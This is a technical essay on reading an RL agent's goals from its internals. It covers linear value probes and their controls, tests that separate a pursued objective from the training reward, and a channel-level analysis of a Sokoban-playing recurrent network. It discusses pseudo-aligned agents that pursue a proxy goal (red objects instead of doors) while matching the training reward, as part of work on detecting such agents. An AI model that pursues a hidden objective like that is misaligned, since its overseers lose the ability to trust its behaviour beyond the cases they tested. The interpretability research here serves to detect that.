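What a distortion suggests depends on whether the agent acts on the distorted estimate. There are four possibilities:

| | Behaviour follows the encoded value | Behaviour does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Encoded value matches the training reward** | The agent may be pursuing the training reward | The network models the training reward, but something else determines its actions |
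| **Encoded value does not match** | The agent may be pursuing something else | The encoded value says little about the goal |

To decide whether the encoded value matches, a researcher should compare it with the return the agent would actually collect. If the agent would wander on the longer path and need 20 steps, the true value of that path is 9.0, not 9.7. A test of whether behaviour follows the value should allow for some randomness, because a softmax policy sometimes takes the worse action even though it follows its estimates.

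A matching value that the agent acts on is reassuring only for the situations tested. In the mazes with red doors, an agent that pursued red things would encode the same values as one that pursued doors. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer "pseudo-aligned" if its objective matches the training objective on past training data but not reliably elsewhere.

A mismatched value that the agent acts on is the best evidence for a different objective, because one substitute reward explains both the estimate and the choices. A network that plays Sokoban may be an example, since its values seem to omit the step cost. But the network could also have wrong values and act on them while pursuing the training reward, if it underestimated the length of the longer path.

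If the value matches but the agent's behaviour departs from it, the estimate may exist only because of critic training, as in the button-presser example. Experiments with the game CoinRun have studied actors and critics that learn different goals, and some language-model agents also seem to represent value without acting on it.

In the remaining case, where the value neither matches the training reward nor guides behaviour, the researcher has only the agent's actions as evidence, and some objective will always fit them. Hubinger and colleagues define the behavioural objective as the one that a perfect method for inferring rewards from behaviour would recover. They suggest that a bottle cap's behavioural objective might just be a reward of 1 for doing what the bottle cap does.

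### Six explanations for a distortion

Suppose again that the decoded values of the 7-step and 13-step routes are equal. A missing step penalty is only one possible reason.

| Explanation | How it could make the routes look equal | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Different objective | The reward that the agent pursues has no step cost | Raise the payment on the long route to 11.2. With a step cost, the short route is still better (10.3 against 9.9); without one, the long route is |
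| Poor approximation | The gap of 0.6 is lost in ordinary estimation error | Lengthen the long route to 67 steps, so that the gap is 6 |
| False belief | The network represents the long route as having 7 steps | Decode the expected length, then give the agent clear evidence of the true length and measure the value again |
| Different horizon | The estimate includes the payment but counts costs for only the next five steps | Compare routes of two and four steps |
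| Faulty probe | The memory encodes the gap in a form that the probe cannot read | Try the same type of probe on a network known to encode such a gap, and try a more flexible probe on this one |
| Unused representation | The actor relies on another estimate, which includes the step cost | Change the decoded estimate and see whether the agent's choice changes |

It makes sense to check the probe and run the intervention first, because the other tests provide evidence about the agent's goal only if the researcher has correctly read something that the agent uses.

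The hardest distinction may be between poor approximation and a different objective. If a network never learned the step cost because the cost was small, one could describe its estimate as an inaccurate prediction of the training reward or as an accurate prediction of a reward without step costs. Lengthening the route helps distinguish the two, because a merely noisy estimate should reflect a gap of 6, while one that omits step costs should not. Further training is a less useful test because it would reduce ordinary errors but also select against any objective that loses reward, so the distortion might shrink in both cases.

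An agent's horizon is also easy to misjudge. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods for inferring rewards tacitly assume that the agent is myopic, considering only the immediate reward. A network also might not discount by the same factor at every step. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that adapted forms of potential shaping exist for agents that discount in other ways, so dropping the assumption of a constant discount factor doesn't remove the ambiguity.

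Tests can also interfere with each other. If every exit in training gave a reward of 11, an agent may not recognise a reward of 11.2 as larger. Its failure to take the longer route would then not be evidence about step costs. A single test is therefore weak evidence. A more convincing result would be one substitute reward that predicts both the encoded values and the choices across many new mazes.

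Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how little one can conclude from actions alone if the agent may be irrational. They describe an agent as a reward together with a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy. For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that connects them. For example, these three pairs fit every deterministic policy:

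- a reward of zero everywhere, with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the policy
- a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that maximises the next reward
- the negative of that reward, with a planner that minimises the next reward

Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that pairs like these are among the simplest compatible with a policy, and that any reasonable explanation has a counterpart with the opposite reward that is about as simple. Part of this argument is semi-formal, because the measure of simplicity depends on the programming language. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help either.

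Their paper is about inferring human preferences from behaviour, where nobody can inspect the planner. In a neural network, a researcher can partly inspect it. If raising the encoded value of an action makes the agent choose it more often, and lowering the value has the opposite effect, this rules out a planner that ignores or minimises that value. The researcher still has to assume which part of the network counts as the planner and which as the reward.

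### Looking for the objective itself

One could also look for the objective in the network's weights instead of deriving a reward from encoded values. One proposal is to train an agent on one reward until it knows its environment well, then train it on an unrelated reward and record which weights change. Because the agent already knows the environment, this second stage should mainly change its objective. Repeating the second stage with many rewards and averaging the updates might cancel out changes specific to any one reward.

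This could work if the network stores an objective and uses it with a model of the environment to choose actions. If the network has learned habits instead, training on a new reward will change those habits, and the weights that change won't contain a separate objective. The goal may also not be in the weights at all. In the T-maze, the weights might contain only a rule for following the arrow, so the place the agent is trying to reach would differ between episodes.

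A more basic objection is that one cannot work out what an agent is pursuing without knowing what it takes to be true. Suppose that fog hides the arrow in part, and the network encodes a value of 0.8 for turning left. The value is the probability that the reward is on the left times the size of the reward:

Q(left) = P(reward is on the left) × reward

An encoded value of 0.8 could come from a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 or a reward of 0.8 with certainty, so dividing the value by the wrong probability gives the wrong reward.

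*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that being able to read an AI's world model would be enough to align it, even if its plans and values remained opaque. Human values concern highly abstract things, and a readable world model would let designers train an AI to aim at these instead of at superficial features of its input. Understanding the world model also helps with reading an objective the AI already has. If the objective concerns doors, a researcher needs to know how the network represents doors. But the essay's argument is about giving an AI the right target, and identifying an existing target takes more than a readable world model. Finding that a network represents both doors and the colour red does not show which of them it is pursuing.

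A researcher can partly answer the objection by changing the evidence and the reward separately. In the foggy T-maze, a second reading of "left" raises the probability from 0.8 to about 0.94. The encoded value should also rise to about 0.94 if it reflects an uncertain reward of 1, but stay at 0.8 if it reflects a certain reward of 0.8. This test assumes that the network updates its expectations roughly according to Bayes' rule, which the researcher could check by decoding the probability from the hidden state.

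Giulianelli, a computational linguist at University College London, has asked in an online discussion whether beliefs and values are good basic units for describing such systems. He adds that nobody can check the value of every state in a large environment, so a useful description would have to be more compact. In small grid worlds, where the number of states is manageable, he and his colleagues have tried combining behavioural tests with an analysis of the network's internals.

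Experiments can test whether a given network separates beliefs from values. Suppose the size of the reward in the T-maze varies between episodes and the agent can see how large it is. An activation that changes with the arrow but not with the size of the reward behaves like a belief, and one that changes with both, in the right proportions, behaves like a value. If the network contains only belief-like activations and the agent still turns the correct way, the agent may have learned a rule for turning without estimating what the turn is worth.

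## Decoding value from hidden activity with probes

The tests in the previous section all start from a value that a researcher has read out of the hidden state, usually with a linear probe. Fitting the probe is easy, but choosing what it should predict and what to compare its score with is harder.

### The procedure

1. Record episodes. The researcher runs the trained agent and saves the hidden state h_t at every step, along with the rewards and, if there is a critic, its output.
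2. Choose a target. This is the number y_t that the probe should predict from h_t.
3. Fit the probe. A linear probe predicts ŷ_t = w·h_t + b, and the fitting algorithm picks the weights w and the constant b that make the squared errors small. It often penalises large weights too, so that the probe relies less on accidental patterns.
4. Test the probe on episodes that played no part in the fitting.
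5. Compare the score with controls, such as the score of the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

The usual score is the share of the target's variance that the probe explains:

R² = 1 − Σ(y_t − ŷ_t)² / Σ(y_t − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the average of the target. A probe scores 1 if its predictions are perfect, 0 if it always predicts the average, and below 0 if it does worse on new episodes than always predicting the average would.

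A probe needs to be tested on whole episodes that were not used to fit it, because consecutive hidden states are often almost identical. If steps 40 and 42 of an episode are used for fitting and step 41 for testing, the probe can do well on step 41 without having learned a relationship that holds in other episodes.

### What the probe should predict

A probe can be trained to predict the critic's output. If the critic reads the same hidden state as the probe, that state fully determines its output, so a sufficiently flexible probe could reach an R² of 1. A high score shows that the hidden state contains the critic's estimate, including its mistakes, so a probe that reproduces outdated values can still score perfectly. If the actor and critic have separate networks, a high score on the actor's hidden state shows instead that the actor carries information that can be used to predict the critic's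 output.

A second option is the return that the agent went on to collect. This needs no critic and tests the hidden state against actual outcomes. But returns depend partly on luck, so even a perfect value estimate can get a low score. Suppose an agent faces gambles that pay 1 or nothing. Half of them pay with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2. The values have a variance of 0.09 and the returns have a variance of 0.25, so a probe that decoded the right probability every time would reach an R² of only 0.36. Averaging many runs from the same situation reduces the effect of luck, but with a recurrent agent the researcher has to restore both the hidden state and the environment before each run.

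A low score against returns may also mean that the memory has lost something. Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*, give the condition for a memory to be good enough for predicting the return G from the history of observations and actions:

E[G | h] = E[G | h, history]

Once we know the hidden state, the full history should not improve the prediction. To check this, we can fit one predictor to the hidden state and another to the hidden state plus recent observations. If the second does clearly better, the hidden state is either missing useful information or holding it in a form the first predictor can't extract.

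The researcher can also use a temporal-difference target, which combines the next reward with the probe's own prediction one step later:

y_t = r + γ(w·h_{t+1} + b)

A probe can be trained to predict the next reward plus its own discounted prediction at the next step. This target contains only one sampled reward, so it is less noisy than the full return. If the probe fits it well, its output satisfies the Bellman equation for the training reward. But the researcher has to assume a discount factor, and where rewards are rare, a probe that always outputs zero has a low average error because it is wrong only on the few rewarded steps.

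All of these targets derive from the training reward, because the critic also learned from it. A probe can therefore predict them well even if the agent has a different goal. In the mazes with red doors, an agent that pursues red things may still carry enough information to predict how soon it will reach a door, and a probe fitted to door rewards will find it. A fairer test would fit a second probe to returns that count red objects, then compare the two probes in mazes where doors and red objects are in different places. This would show what the agent can predict, but only an intervention could show which prediction guides its actions.

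### Controls for a probe

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) applies an unusually complete set of controls to recurrent agents. Its probes decode the hidden state of the task rather than value, but the same controls apply to value probes.

Each task contains a simple machine that moves between a few states as symbols arrive. The agent chooses about half of the symbols, and the rest are random. The agent sees every symbol but never the machine's state, and it earns a reward of 1 if the machine finishes in an accepting state. In the parity task, for example, the state records whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, and the agent earns the reward if the final count is even. A researcher who knows the machine can calculate the correct state at every step and the best achievable success rate.

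Accuracy alone is hard to interpret when the agent spends most of its time in one state. Allchin therefore reports a probe's recovery, where acc is its accuracy on new episodes and maj is the accuracy of always guessing the commonest state:

recovery = (acc − maj) / (1 − maj)

If the most common state accounts for 60% of the steps, a probe that is right 80% of the time has a recovery of 0.5, because its accuracy is halfway between the 60% from always guessing that state and 100%. For value, R² similarly measures how much the probe improves on always predicting the average.

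The agent's behaviour can also affect the score, because an agent that keeps the machine in one or two states gives the probe few examples of the others. An on-policy probe uses the agent's own episodes, and an off-policy probe uses episodes from random play. Allchin compared them on 153 randomly generated machines, counting a probe as failed if its average recovery over five training runs was below 0.5. On-policy probes failed on 106 machines and off-policy probes on 112, and both failed on 102. A more flexible, nonlinear probe still failed on 103 of the 106 machines where on-policy probes had failed. The agents' behaviour and the simplicity of the probe therefore explain few of the failures.

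The network was large enough to track the state, because the same kind of network learned to do so when Allchin trained it with the correct state as its target. Training on reward had not produced that representation. Most of the failures were on machines where no symbol ever sends two different states to the same successor, so the agent has to keep a running count for the whole episode. Probes failed on 86 of the 103 machines of this kind and 20 of the other 50.

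Off-policy probing is more complicated for value. An agent's value is the return under its own policy, so returns collected by a random player would be the wrong target. The researcher would have to use random play to reach an unusual situation, updating the agent's hidden state at each step, then let the agent take over and record the return from that point. This may be worthwhile in a game like Sokoban, where a good player seldom reaches hopeless positions and its own episodes therefore contain few low values.

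On a task where the sequence has to end in 101, Allchin's edits along the decoded direction changed the agent's action as predicted in 4% to 47% of cases, depending on the training run. Control edits of the same size in a random direction did so in 4% to 7%. In two of the five runs, edits along the decoded direction worked no better than random ones, so networks with the same architecture and training can differ in whether their actions respond to a decodable quantity.

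Parity also shows why a value probe can fail on a good agent. With one symbol left, the agent has a 50% chance of choosing it, and if it does, it can always make the count even. Otherwise the symbol is random, and the count ends even half the time. The probability of reward is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, whether the count is currently even or odd, and it is also 0.75 with more symbols left. A perfect player must know the state to choose the right final symbol, but the state doesn't affect V until that symbol has arrived. V is therefore almost constant, and a value probe would have very little variation to predict.

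### The value probes on the Sokoban network

Taufeeque and colleagues fitted value probes to predict the critic's output from the memory of their recurrent Sokoban agent. They recorded activations on hard levels and left out the first five steps of each episode, when the agent's plan is still forming. The memory has three layers, each with 64 numbers for every square of a 10 × 10 board. Each probe received this memory in one of three forms.

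| Input to the probe | Numbers per example | R², depending on the layer |
|---|---|---|
| The whole board | 6,400 | 97.7% to 99.7% |
| The average over all squares | 64 | 95.2% to 99.5% |
| One square at a time | 64 | 41.0% to 79.2% |

Finding the value in the memory is not very surprising, since the actor and critic share it. But a layer of 256 units separates the memory from the critic's output, so it was less certain that a linear probe could decode the value.

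Taufeeque and colleagues doubt that these probes found a stored value. They think the whole-board and averaged probes are probably counting the squares the agent will step on. Suppose some combination of the 64 numbers equals 1 on every square of the planned route and 0 elsewhere. If the route covers 15 squares, the average over the board is 0.15, and multiplying this by one constant and adding another gives an estimate of value. A linear probe can find something close to such a combination, because the probes for the agent's upcoming directions also predict which squares it will visit.

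The value depends heavily on the length of the route. With the discount factor of 0.97 used in training, the reward of 10 for finishing a level is worth 7.4 from ten steps away and 4.0 from thirty. Taufeeque and colleagues say that the number of squares still to visit almost fully determines the value. Probes would therefore score nearly as well on a network that stored only a plan as on one that also stored the plan's value.

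They hoped the probe for single squares would reveal more, because squares on different candidate routes might carry different values if the agent compared plans by their value. They inspected the probe's output by eye and found no such pattern. Partly for this reason, they conclude with low confidence that the agent doesn't search by generating several plans and picking the one with the highest value. They add that it might search using some other measure of how good a plan is.

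However, the single-square probe was not well suited to finding the value of a route. Its target for all 100 squares was the critic's output for the whole board, so fitting favored the use of board-wide information at every square. Some of this information is available because the network feeds averages and maxima of its activations over the board back into every square at each step. That may account for much of the 41% to 79%. A better target would be the return the agent would collect if it took the route through the probed square.

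A probe with a high R² can also miss the part of the value that matters most for questions about goals. If the critic's output had a standard deviation of 4, an R² of 99.7% would leave a typical error of about 0.22, more than twice Sokoban's step penalty of 0.1. Researchers who want to know whether a network's values include such a small penalty have to examine it directly.

Taufeeque and colleagues also describe how to turn a probe into an intervention. For a probe with weights p, they replace the activations h by

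h′ = h + (p/‖p‖²) · max(0, α − p·h)

This is the smallest change that raises the probe's output to a chosen level α, and it is zero if the output is already above α. With a probe for the directions in which boxes will move, which had an F1 score of 86.4, such edits changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 49% of cases. With a probe for the next box the agent will push, which had an F1 score of 74.2, they did so in only 5.5%. The reported interventions concern moves, boxes and targets. The same formula would work for a value probe, but raising the overall value of a position would not favour one move over another. Testing whether value guides the agent's choices would require changing the value of one option relative to the rest.

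### Searching for value without labels

In an initial exploration posted on the forum LessWrong, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues tried to find value without using the training reward. Their agents played two-player Pong and were convolutional networks with no recurrent memory. The team mostly studied one agent whose actor and critic had separate networks.

Pong is a zero-sum game, so a position that is good for one player is equally bad for the other. The team recorded each moment of a match from both players' viewpoints, s and s̄, and ran both through the same network. They then looked for a direction in the activations whose output f, between −1 and 1, changes sign when the viewpoint changes. The approach adapts contrast-consistent search, a method for language models that compares a prompt ending in "yes" with the same prompt ending in "no". The probe minimises

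L = L_consistency + αL_informative

L_consistency = (f(s) + f(s̄))²

L_informative = (1 − |f(s)|)² + (1 − |f(s̄)|)²

Here α sets the weight of the informative term. The consistency term is zero when the two outputs are exact opposites. It is also zero if every output is zero, which the informative term prevents by pushing both outputs away from zero.

With some versions of the informative term, Dumas and colleagues found directions in the critic's late layers that behaved like value. In the policy network, the method instead found directions that tracked which side of the screen the ball was on or approaching. Changing α did not help much. As a baseline, they trained supervised probes to predict the critic's output, and these did find a representation of value in the policy network. They judged these results from visualisations and did not calculate how closely any probe matched the critic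 or the actual returns.

The loss explains much of the failure. A feature that equals 1 when the ball is on the player's own side and −1 when it is on the other side changes sign with the viewpoint and is never close to zero, so it achieves a perfect loss of 0. The team noticed that their critic gave most positions a value near zero until the ball had passed a paddle. When the outputs from both viewpoints are near zero, the consistency term is 0 but the informative term is close to 2, so the loss is about 2α. For any positive α, the ball's position therefore achieves a lower loss than an accurate estimate of who is winning. The method's failure in the policy network is weak evidence about whether that network encodes value.

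One remedy is to remove the ball's position from the activations before fitting the probe. The team tried this kind of normalisation but did not test it thoroughly, and they expect that in more complex games it may be hard to identify all such features without supervision.

A commenter asked how the idea could extend to games with a single player, which have no opposing viewpoint. The team replied with notes by one of its members, Robert Klassert. He proposed recording episodes from the agent and from several noisier versions of it, then fitting a value probe v for the agent and a probe v_i for each noisy version. The loss could combine several terms:

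| Term to minimise | What it demands of the decoded value | Uses the training reward |
|---|---|---|
| (v(s_t) − r − γv(s_{t+1}))² | It obeys the Bellman equation | Yes |
| (v(s_t) − G_t)² | It matches the return G_t that followed | Yes |
| Minus the variance of v | It differs between states | No |
| (v(s) − v_i(s) − σ_i(s)²)² | It is at least as high for the agent as for noisy version i | No |

In the last row, σ_i(s)² is learned and can't be negative, so the term allows the agent to have any advantage over its noisy version but no disadvantage.

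The commenter objected that using the true reward felt like "cheating", and suggested learning from a feature's effect on behaviour instead. They added that this would make it hard to separate what happens from what the agent expected to happen. Klassert's last term does not use the reward, but it is too easy to satisfy, because any feature can serve as v if v_i is the same feature with a lower constant. Without the reward terms, nothing in the loss would favour value over other features.

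### Recurrent networks that learn to predict reward

Neuroscientists have trained small recurrent networks on tasks in which the correct value is known at every moment. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) models an experiment in which mice smelled an odour and received a drop of liquid between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds later. In one version the reward always came, and in the other the experimenters left it out on 10% of trials. The mice's actions did not affect the reward, so the networks only had to predict it, which makes them equivalent to a recurrent critic without an actor.

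Each network was a GRU with 50 units. Every 0.2 seconds it received one of three inputs (odour, reward or nothing) and produced a value estimate that was a linear function of its hidden state. The team used temporal-difference errors to train both the recurrent and output weights, and trained twelve networks on each version.

The task needs memory because most inputs are blank, and what a blank input implies about reward depends on how long ago the odour came. Suppose 5% of rewards arrive at the latest possible moment, and no reward has come before then. In the first version of the task, every trial is rewarded, so the reward is now certain. In the second, 10% of trials have no reward, so the probability is 0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1), or about 0.31, and a reward should be a considerable surprise. Dopamine neurons in mice had responded less to later rewards in the first version and more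 in the second. The trained networks' prediction errors showed the same pattern, and nearly matched those of a model that calculates exact beliefs before estimating value.

Hennig and colleagues then checked whether the networks had learned to encode those beliefs, which consist of 25 probabilities. A linear readout of the hidden state explained 61% of the variance in the beliefs in the first version and 67% in the second, compared with 38% and 41% for the same networks before training. Value is a single number, so learning to predict it added considerable information that the target did not directly contain.

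The untrained networks' scores show that a probe can decode value even when the recurrent weights are random. A random recurrent network stays active for a while after each input, and its units' activity changes over time in different ways, so a linear readout can combine them into many different functions of the time since the last odour. With random weights of a suitable scale and only the output weights trained, the network estimated value almost as well as a fully trained one. Decoding value from a trained network's memory therefore does not show that training put it there, and the score has to be compared with that of a random network of the same size.

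Networks with only two units learned to predict value accurately, but a readout of their activity matched the beliefs much less well than in larger networks. Accurate value estimates evidently don't require a full representation of beliefs in this task.

Trained and untrained networks differed most clearly in how their activity changed over time. The team gave each network a single odour or reward, then no further input, and measured how long its activity took to return to rest. An observer with exact beliefs should wait 14 time steps after an odour, the latest a reward can come, but only 10 after a reward, the minimum gap before the next trial. Every trained network took longer to settle after an odour than after a reward, whereas the untrained networks did not. Unlike the decoding scores, this measure separated trained from untrained networks at every size.

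In another task, the reward was either 1 or 10 microlitres and could change size every five trials without any signal. The input between trials was the same for both reward sizes, but an example network settled into different patterns of activity depending on the size of recent rewards. These patterns persisted through gaps between trials as long as any in training, and merged only after longer gaps. The hidden state here carried an expectation about reward size, which the network could not get from the current input.

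### Reading value from an actor's memory

An actor whose memory was not trained with a value loss is a more informative case than a critic. *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks* (Song, Yang and Wang, 2017) describes a setup close to this, with two recurrent networks of 100 units each. The decision network chooses actions, and the value network predicts future return from the decision network's activity and chosen actions.

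The value network's errors adjust only its own weights. Its prediction influences the decision network's training, because the learning algorithm subtracts it from the actual return to calculate whether an outcome was better than expected. But the algorithm never changes the decision network to make its activity more predictive of return. In effect, the value network is a probe that trains alongside the agent. Song and colleagues describe it as a readout of value information implicit in the policy.

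One of their tasks copies a classic experiment on monkeys. The network receives noisy evidence for "left" and "right" and has to wait for a signal before choosing. The reward is 1 for a correct choice, 0 for a wrong choice, and -1 for choosing early. As evidence comes in, the activity of units in the decision network rises or falls according to how strongly the evidence favours one side. The value network's prediction rises with the strength of the evidence, whichever side it favours.

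The value network therefore has to compute something like an absolute value. If x is the accumulated evidence, positive for right and negative for left, the expected reward depends on |x|. When left and right are equally common, the best linear prediction of |x| from x is a constant, with an R² of 0. A researcher using a linear probe on x would conclude that the value is absent, even though it can be computed from x alone. The decision network's units can't have negative activity, which may help a linear probe. If one unit's activity measures how far x is above zero and another's measures how far x is below zero, their sum is |x|.

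Because the value network has its own memory, its success shows only that the decision network's activity over time contains enough information to predict return, not that a single hidden state does. Like other critics, it is not used to choose actions after training, but Song and colleagues point out that learning is much less reliable without it.

In a harder version, the actor has to use something like value. On half of the trials, a third option with a guaranteed reward of 0.7 appears after the evidence ends. Taking it is the better choice whenever the network's chance of being correct is below 70%. This task resembles the corridor with a reward for stopping.

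The trained network took the certain reward more often when the evidence was weak or brief. When it declined the offer, it was right more often than on equally difficult trials without an offer, so it must have relied on the evidence from that particular trial and not just on how hard such trials usually are. However, the certain reward was always 0.7, so a fixed threshold on the strength of the evidence would have been enough to produce this behavior.

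### Value that changes while the weights stay fixed

A recurrent network can learn what things are worth while it runs, as well as during training. Duan, Schulman and Chen (2016), in *RL²*, trained recurrent networks on many different tasks. The networks received their past actions and rewards as input and kept their memory across several episodes of the same task. A slow, ordinary learning algorithm sets the weights, which then implement a fast learning algorithm. The activations store what the fast algorithm has learned about the current task. On small new tasks, the trained networks performed close to human-designed algorithms with guarantees of optimality.

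Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, studied the internals of a network of this kind, an LSTM trained on two-armed bandits. In each episode, the agent repeatedly chose between two options with unknown reward probabilities, which changed from one episode to the next. After training, they froze the weights and gave the network new bandits. It tried both arms, gradually settled on the better one, and lost about as little reward as standard bandit algorithms.

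If all payoff probabilities were equally likely beforehand and the left arm of a two-armed bandit has paid on three of four tries, its expected payoff is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 0.67. This number has to come from the agent's activations. The next observation doesn't contain it, and neither do the weights, because the better arm differs between episodes. If the two arms' probabilities always add up to 1, the same four tries also imply an expected payoff of about 0.33 for the right arm, which the agent hasn't tried. Networks trained on bandits linked in this way found the better arm faster.

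Wang and Kurth-Nelson simulated an experiment on monkeys and correlated the activity of individual units with the last action, the last reward, the combination of the two and the current value of the choice, controlling for the other factors. They found units that encoded each of these, just as experimenters had found neurons encoding each in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex. In another simulation, stable periods alternated with periods in which the payoff probabilities kept changing. About 37% of the units tracked this volatility, and the network adjusted faster to new outcomes when volatility was higher. Its effective learning rate, meaning how far one outcome shifts its choices, was orders of magnitude larger than the learning rate of 0.00005 that the training algorithm had used to adjust the weights.

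The same LSTM produced both the actions and a value estimate, so value training affected the units directly, as in the Sokoban network. Correlations with individual units also don't show that the choices depend on those units. Because the weights were frozen, any change in behaviour within an episode came from the activations.

For a network like this, the researcher has to test the probe on new bandits as well as new episodes. If the left arm was better in most of the recorded data, a probe could predict the return quite well from whether the agent is currently choosing left. That probe would fail on a bandit with the reward probabilities reversed, whereas the output of a probe that decodes the network's running estimate should adjust within a few trials.

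## Where a Sokoban-playing network stores its values

Value probes could predict how good a whole Sokoban position was, but they did not reveal a separate value for each route a box might take. Researchers later traced the weights of the same network and found activations that help select routes. They first presented these activations as a value function, but later became more cautious about that interpretation.

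### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a board until every box stands on a target. The player can push one box at a time but can't pull, so a box in a corner is stuck, and a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. The network trained on levels from Boxoban, a public collection. Each level has four boxes and four targets on a 10 × 10 board with walls around the edge.

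The training reward has four parts:

- −0.1 for every step
- +1 for pushing a box onto a target
- −1 for pushing a box off a target
- +10 for solving the level

Without discounting, an agent that solves a level in 40 steps gets a return of 4 + 10 − 4 = 10. An agent that places three boxes and then stays stuck until the evaluation limit of 120 steps gets 3 − 12 = −9. Solving the level therefore affects the return far more than saving a few steps.

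*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) introduced the architecture, Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory has the same layout as the board. The network has three such layers with 32 channels each, and every channel holds one number per square. To update a square, the network combines numbers from that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. A kernel is the 3×3 grid of these weights that connects one channel to another.

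All three layers run three times per move, which gives nine layers of computation. Researchers call each run a tick. Apart from some board-wide averages and maxima, information travels only one square per layer, so a long route can take several moves to work out, and the memory has to hold the unfinished route in the meantime. After the last tick, a layer of 256 units turns the activations into action scores and the critic's value estimate.

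For their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues trained the network, which has about 1.29 million weights, on 900,000 levels for 2 billion steps. It solved 99.3% of new levels of the kind it had trained on, 76.6% of medium levels and 42.8% of hard ones. The medium and hard sets consist of levels that earlier DRC agents had failed to solve.

### From behaviour to mechanism

A DRC network has no built-in model of Sokoban and no built-in search procedure. Guez and colleagues argued that it nevertheless plans, because it generalised to new levels, learned from relatively few of them, and solved more when it had extra time before its first move. Their best DRC agent solved 99% of test levels after a billion training steps, compared with 96% for a large ResNet, which has no recurrent memory.

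A researcher can give the network extra time by feeding it the opening position several times without carrying out its moves. Six of these thinking steps raised the 2024 network's success rate on medium levels from 76.6% to 81.3%. The network also learned to gain time by walking in circles. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan they decoded from its memory changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times.

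Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by an agent's behavior, leaving open what happens inside the agent. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Bush, Chung and colleagues, used linear probes to examine the internals of a separately trained DRC agent. For each square, the probes decoded the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square. In some levels, the decoded plan first followed an obvious but blocked route, then switched to a longer one that worked.

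Bush and colleagues then built 200 levels with a short and a long walking route, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. The agent normally took the short route. Adding the probes' directions to the third layer's memory made it take the long walking route in 98.8% of cases and the long pushing route in 80.6%. Directions from random probes did so in 27.8% and 4.1%. The agent was evidently using the decoded plan, but these experiments don't show what makes one plan replace another.

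In *Interpreting learned search* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues addressed that question by examining the 2024 network channel by channel. A revised version appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

### Path channels

Many of the network's channels correspond to a direction of movement. A strong activation in a box-right channel at some square means that a box will leave that square to the right. If the plan is to push a box two squares right and then one down, box-right channels are active on its current square and the next one, and box-down channels are active on the square where it turns. Other channels represent the agent's own path in the same way. Taufeeque and colleagues call both kinds path channels.

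An LSTM keeps two sets of activations, the output of each layer and an internal cell state. The probes in the previous section used both, but the network relies more on the output to solve levels. When the researchers replaced the cell state with its average at the start of every move, the solve rate fell by about 21%, whereas doing the same to the output left the network unable to solve any levels. They therefore concentrated on the 96 output channels.

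| Type of channel | Number | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The direction in which a box will leave a square |
| Agent movement | 10 | The direction in which the agent will leave a square |
| Combined path | 29 | Two or more directions together |
| Next action, local | 4 | The next move, marked around the agent |
| Next action, board-wide | 4 | The next move, copied to every square |
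| Entity | 8 | Mostly the targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unclear |

The box-movement, agent-movement and combined channels make up the 59 path channels.

The network uses separate short-term and long-term channels to handle two boxes crossing the same square in different directions, for which a single set of arrows would not be enough. Short-term channels predict roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels predict moves from about 10 to 50 steps ahead. If one box will cross a square to the right and another will later cross it downwards, a short-term channel marks the first push and a long-term channel holds the second. The active short-term right channel suppresses the short-term down channel until the first box has passed. The second push then transfers from the long-term channel to the short-term down channel.

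The researchers used AUC to measure how well individual channels predicted future moves. AUC is the probability that a channel is more active at a random square where the predicted move will happen than at a random square where it won't. Together, the channels had an AUC above 95% for moves up to 50 steps ahead.

Researchers labeled the network's channels by inspecting them, then checked the labels with a regression that predicted each channel's activations from features of the current board and from future moves. For box-movement channels, the correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged 66%, compared with 21% when the regression used only the current board. These channels therefore carry considerable information about future moves, although the regression leaves part of their activity unexplained.

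### How the network builds a route

When a level appears, kernels that process the image start short route segments at the boxes and targets. For example, a box-right channel activates on squares to the right of a box, where the box could go, and to the left of a target, where a box could come from.

Other kernels then lengthen these pieces. Some copy the activation of a box-right channel one square to the right, extending a route forward from a box, and others copy it one square to the left, extending a route backward from a target. Turn kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, so a route moving right can continue downwards. Their weights are smaller than those of the straight-line kernels, so routes tend to continue straight until something stops them.

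Taufeeque and colleagues regard these kernels as part of a transition model, a representation of how actions change the game. A kernel that shifts the activation of a box-right channel one square to the right encodes the learned rule that pushing a box right moves it one square that way.

On their own, the same kernels would extend a route through walls and past targets. Inputs from the image and from channels that mark targets prevent this by adding negative activation at those squares.

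The agent must also reach the box before pushing it. Agent-movement channels copy the box's route, shifted by one square because the agent stands behind the box, and add a second route from the agent to the box. The next-action channels pick out the part of this route at the agent's square and copy it across the whole board, where the final layer reads it. After the move, the new image cancels the activation for the part of the plan the agent has just carried out.

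### A box with two routes

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes are visible in the path channels at the second tick of the first move. On the box's square, the activations for "down" and "right" are almost equal. If the network stored only its final choice, the unused route would not appear.

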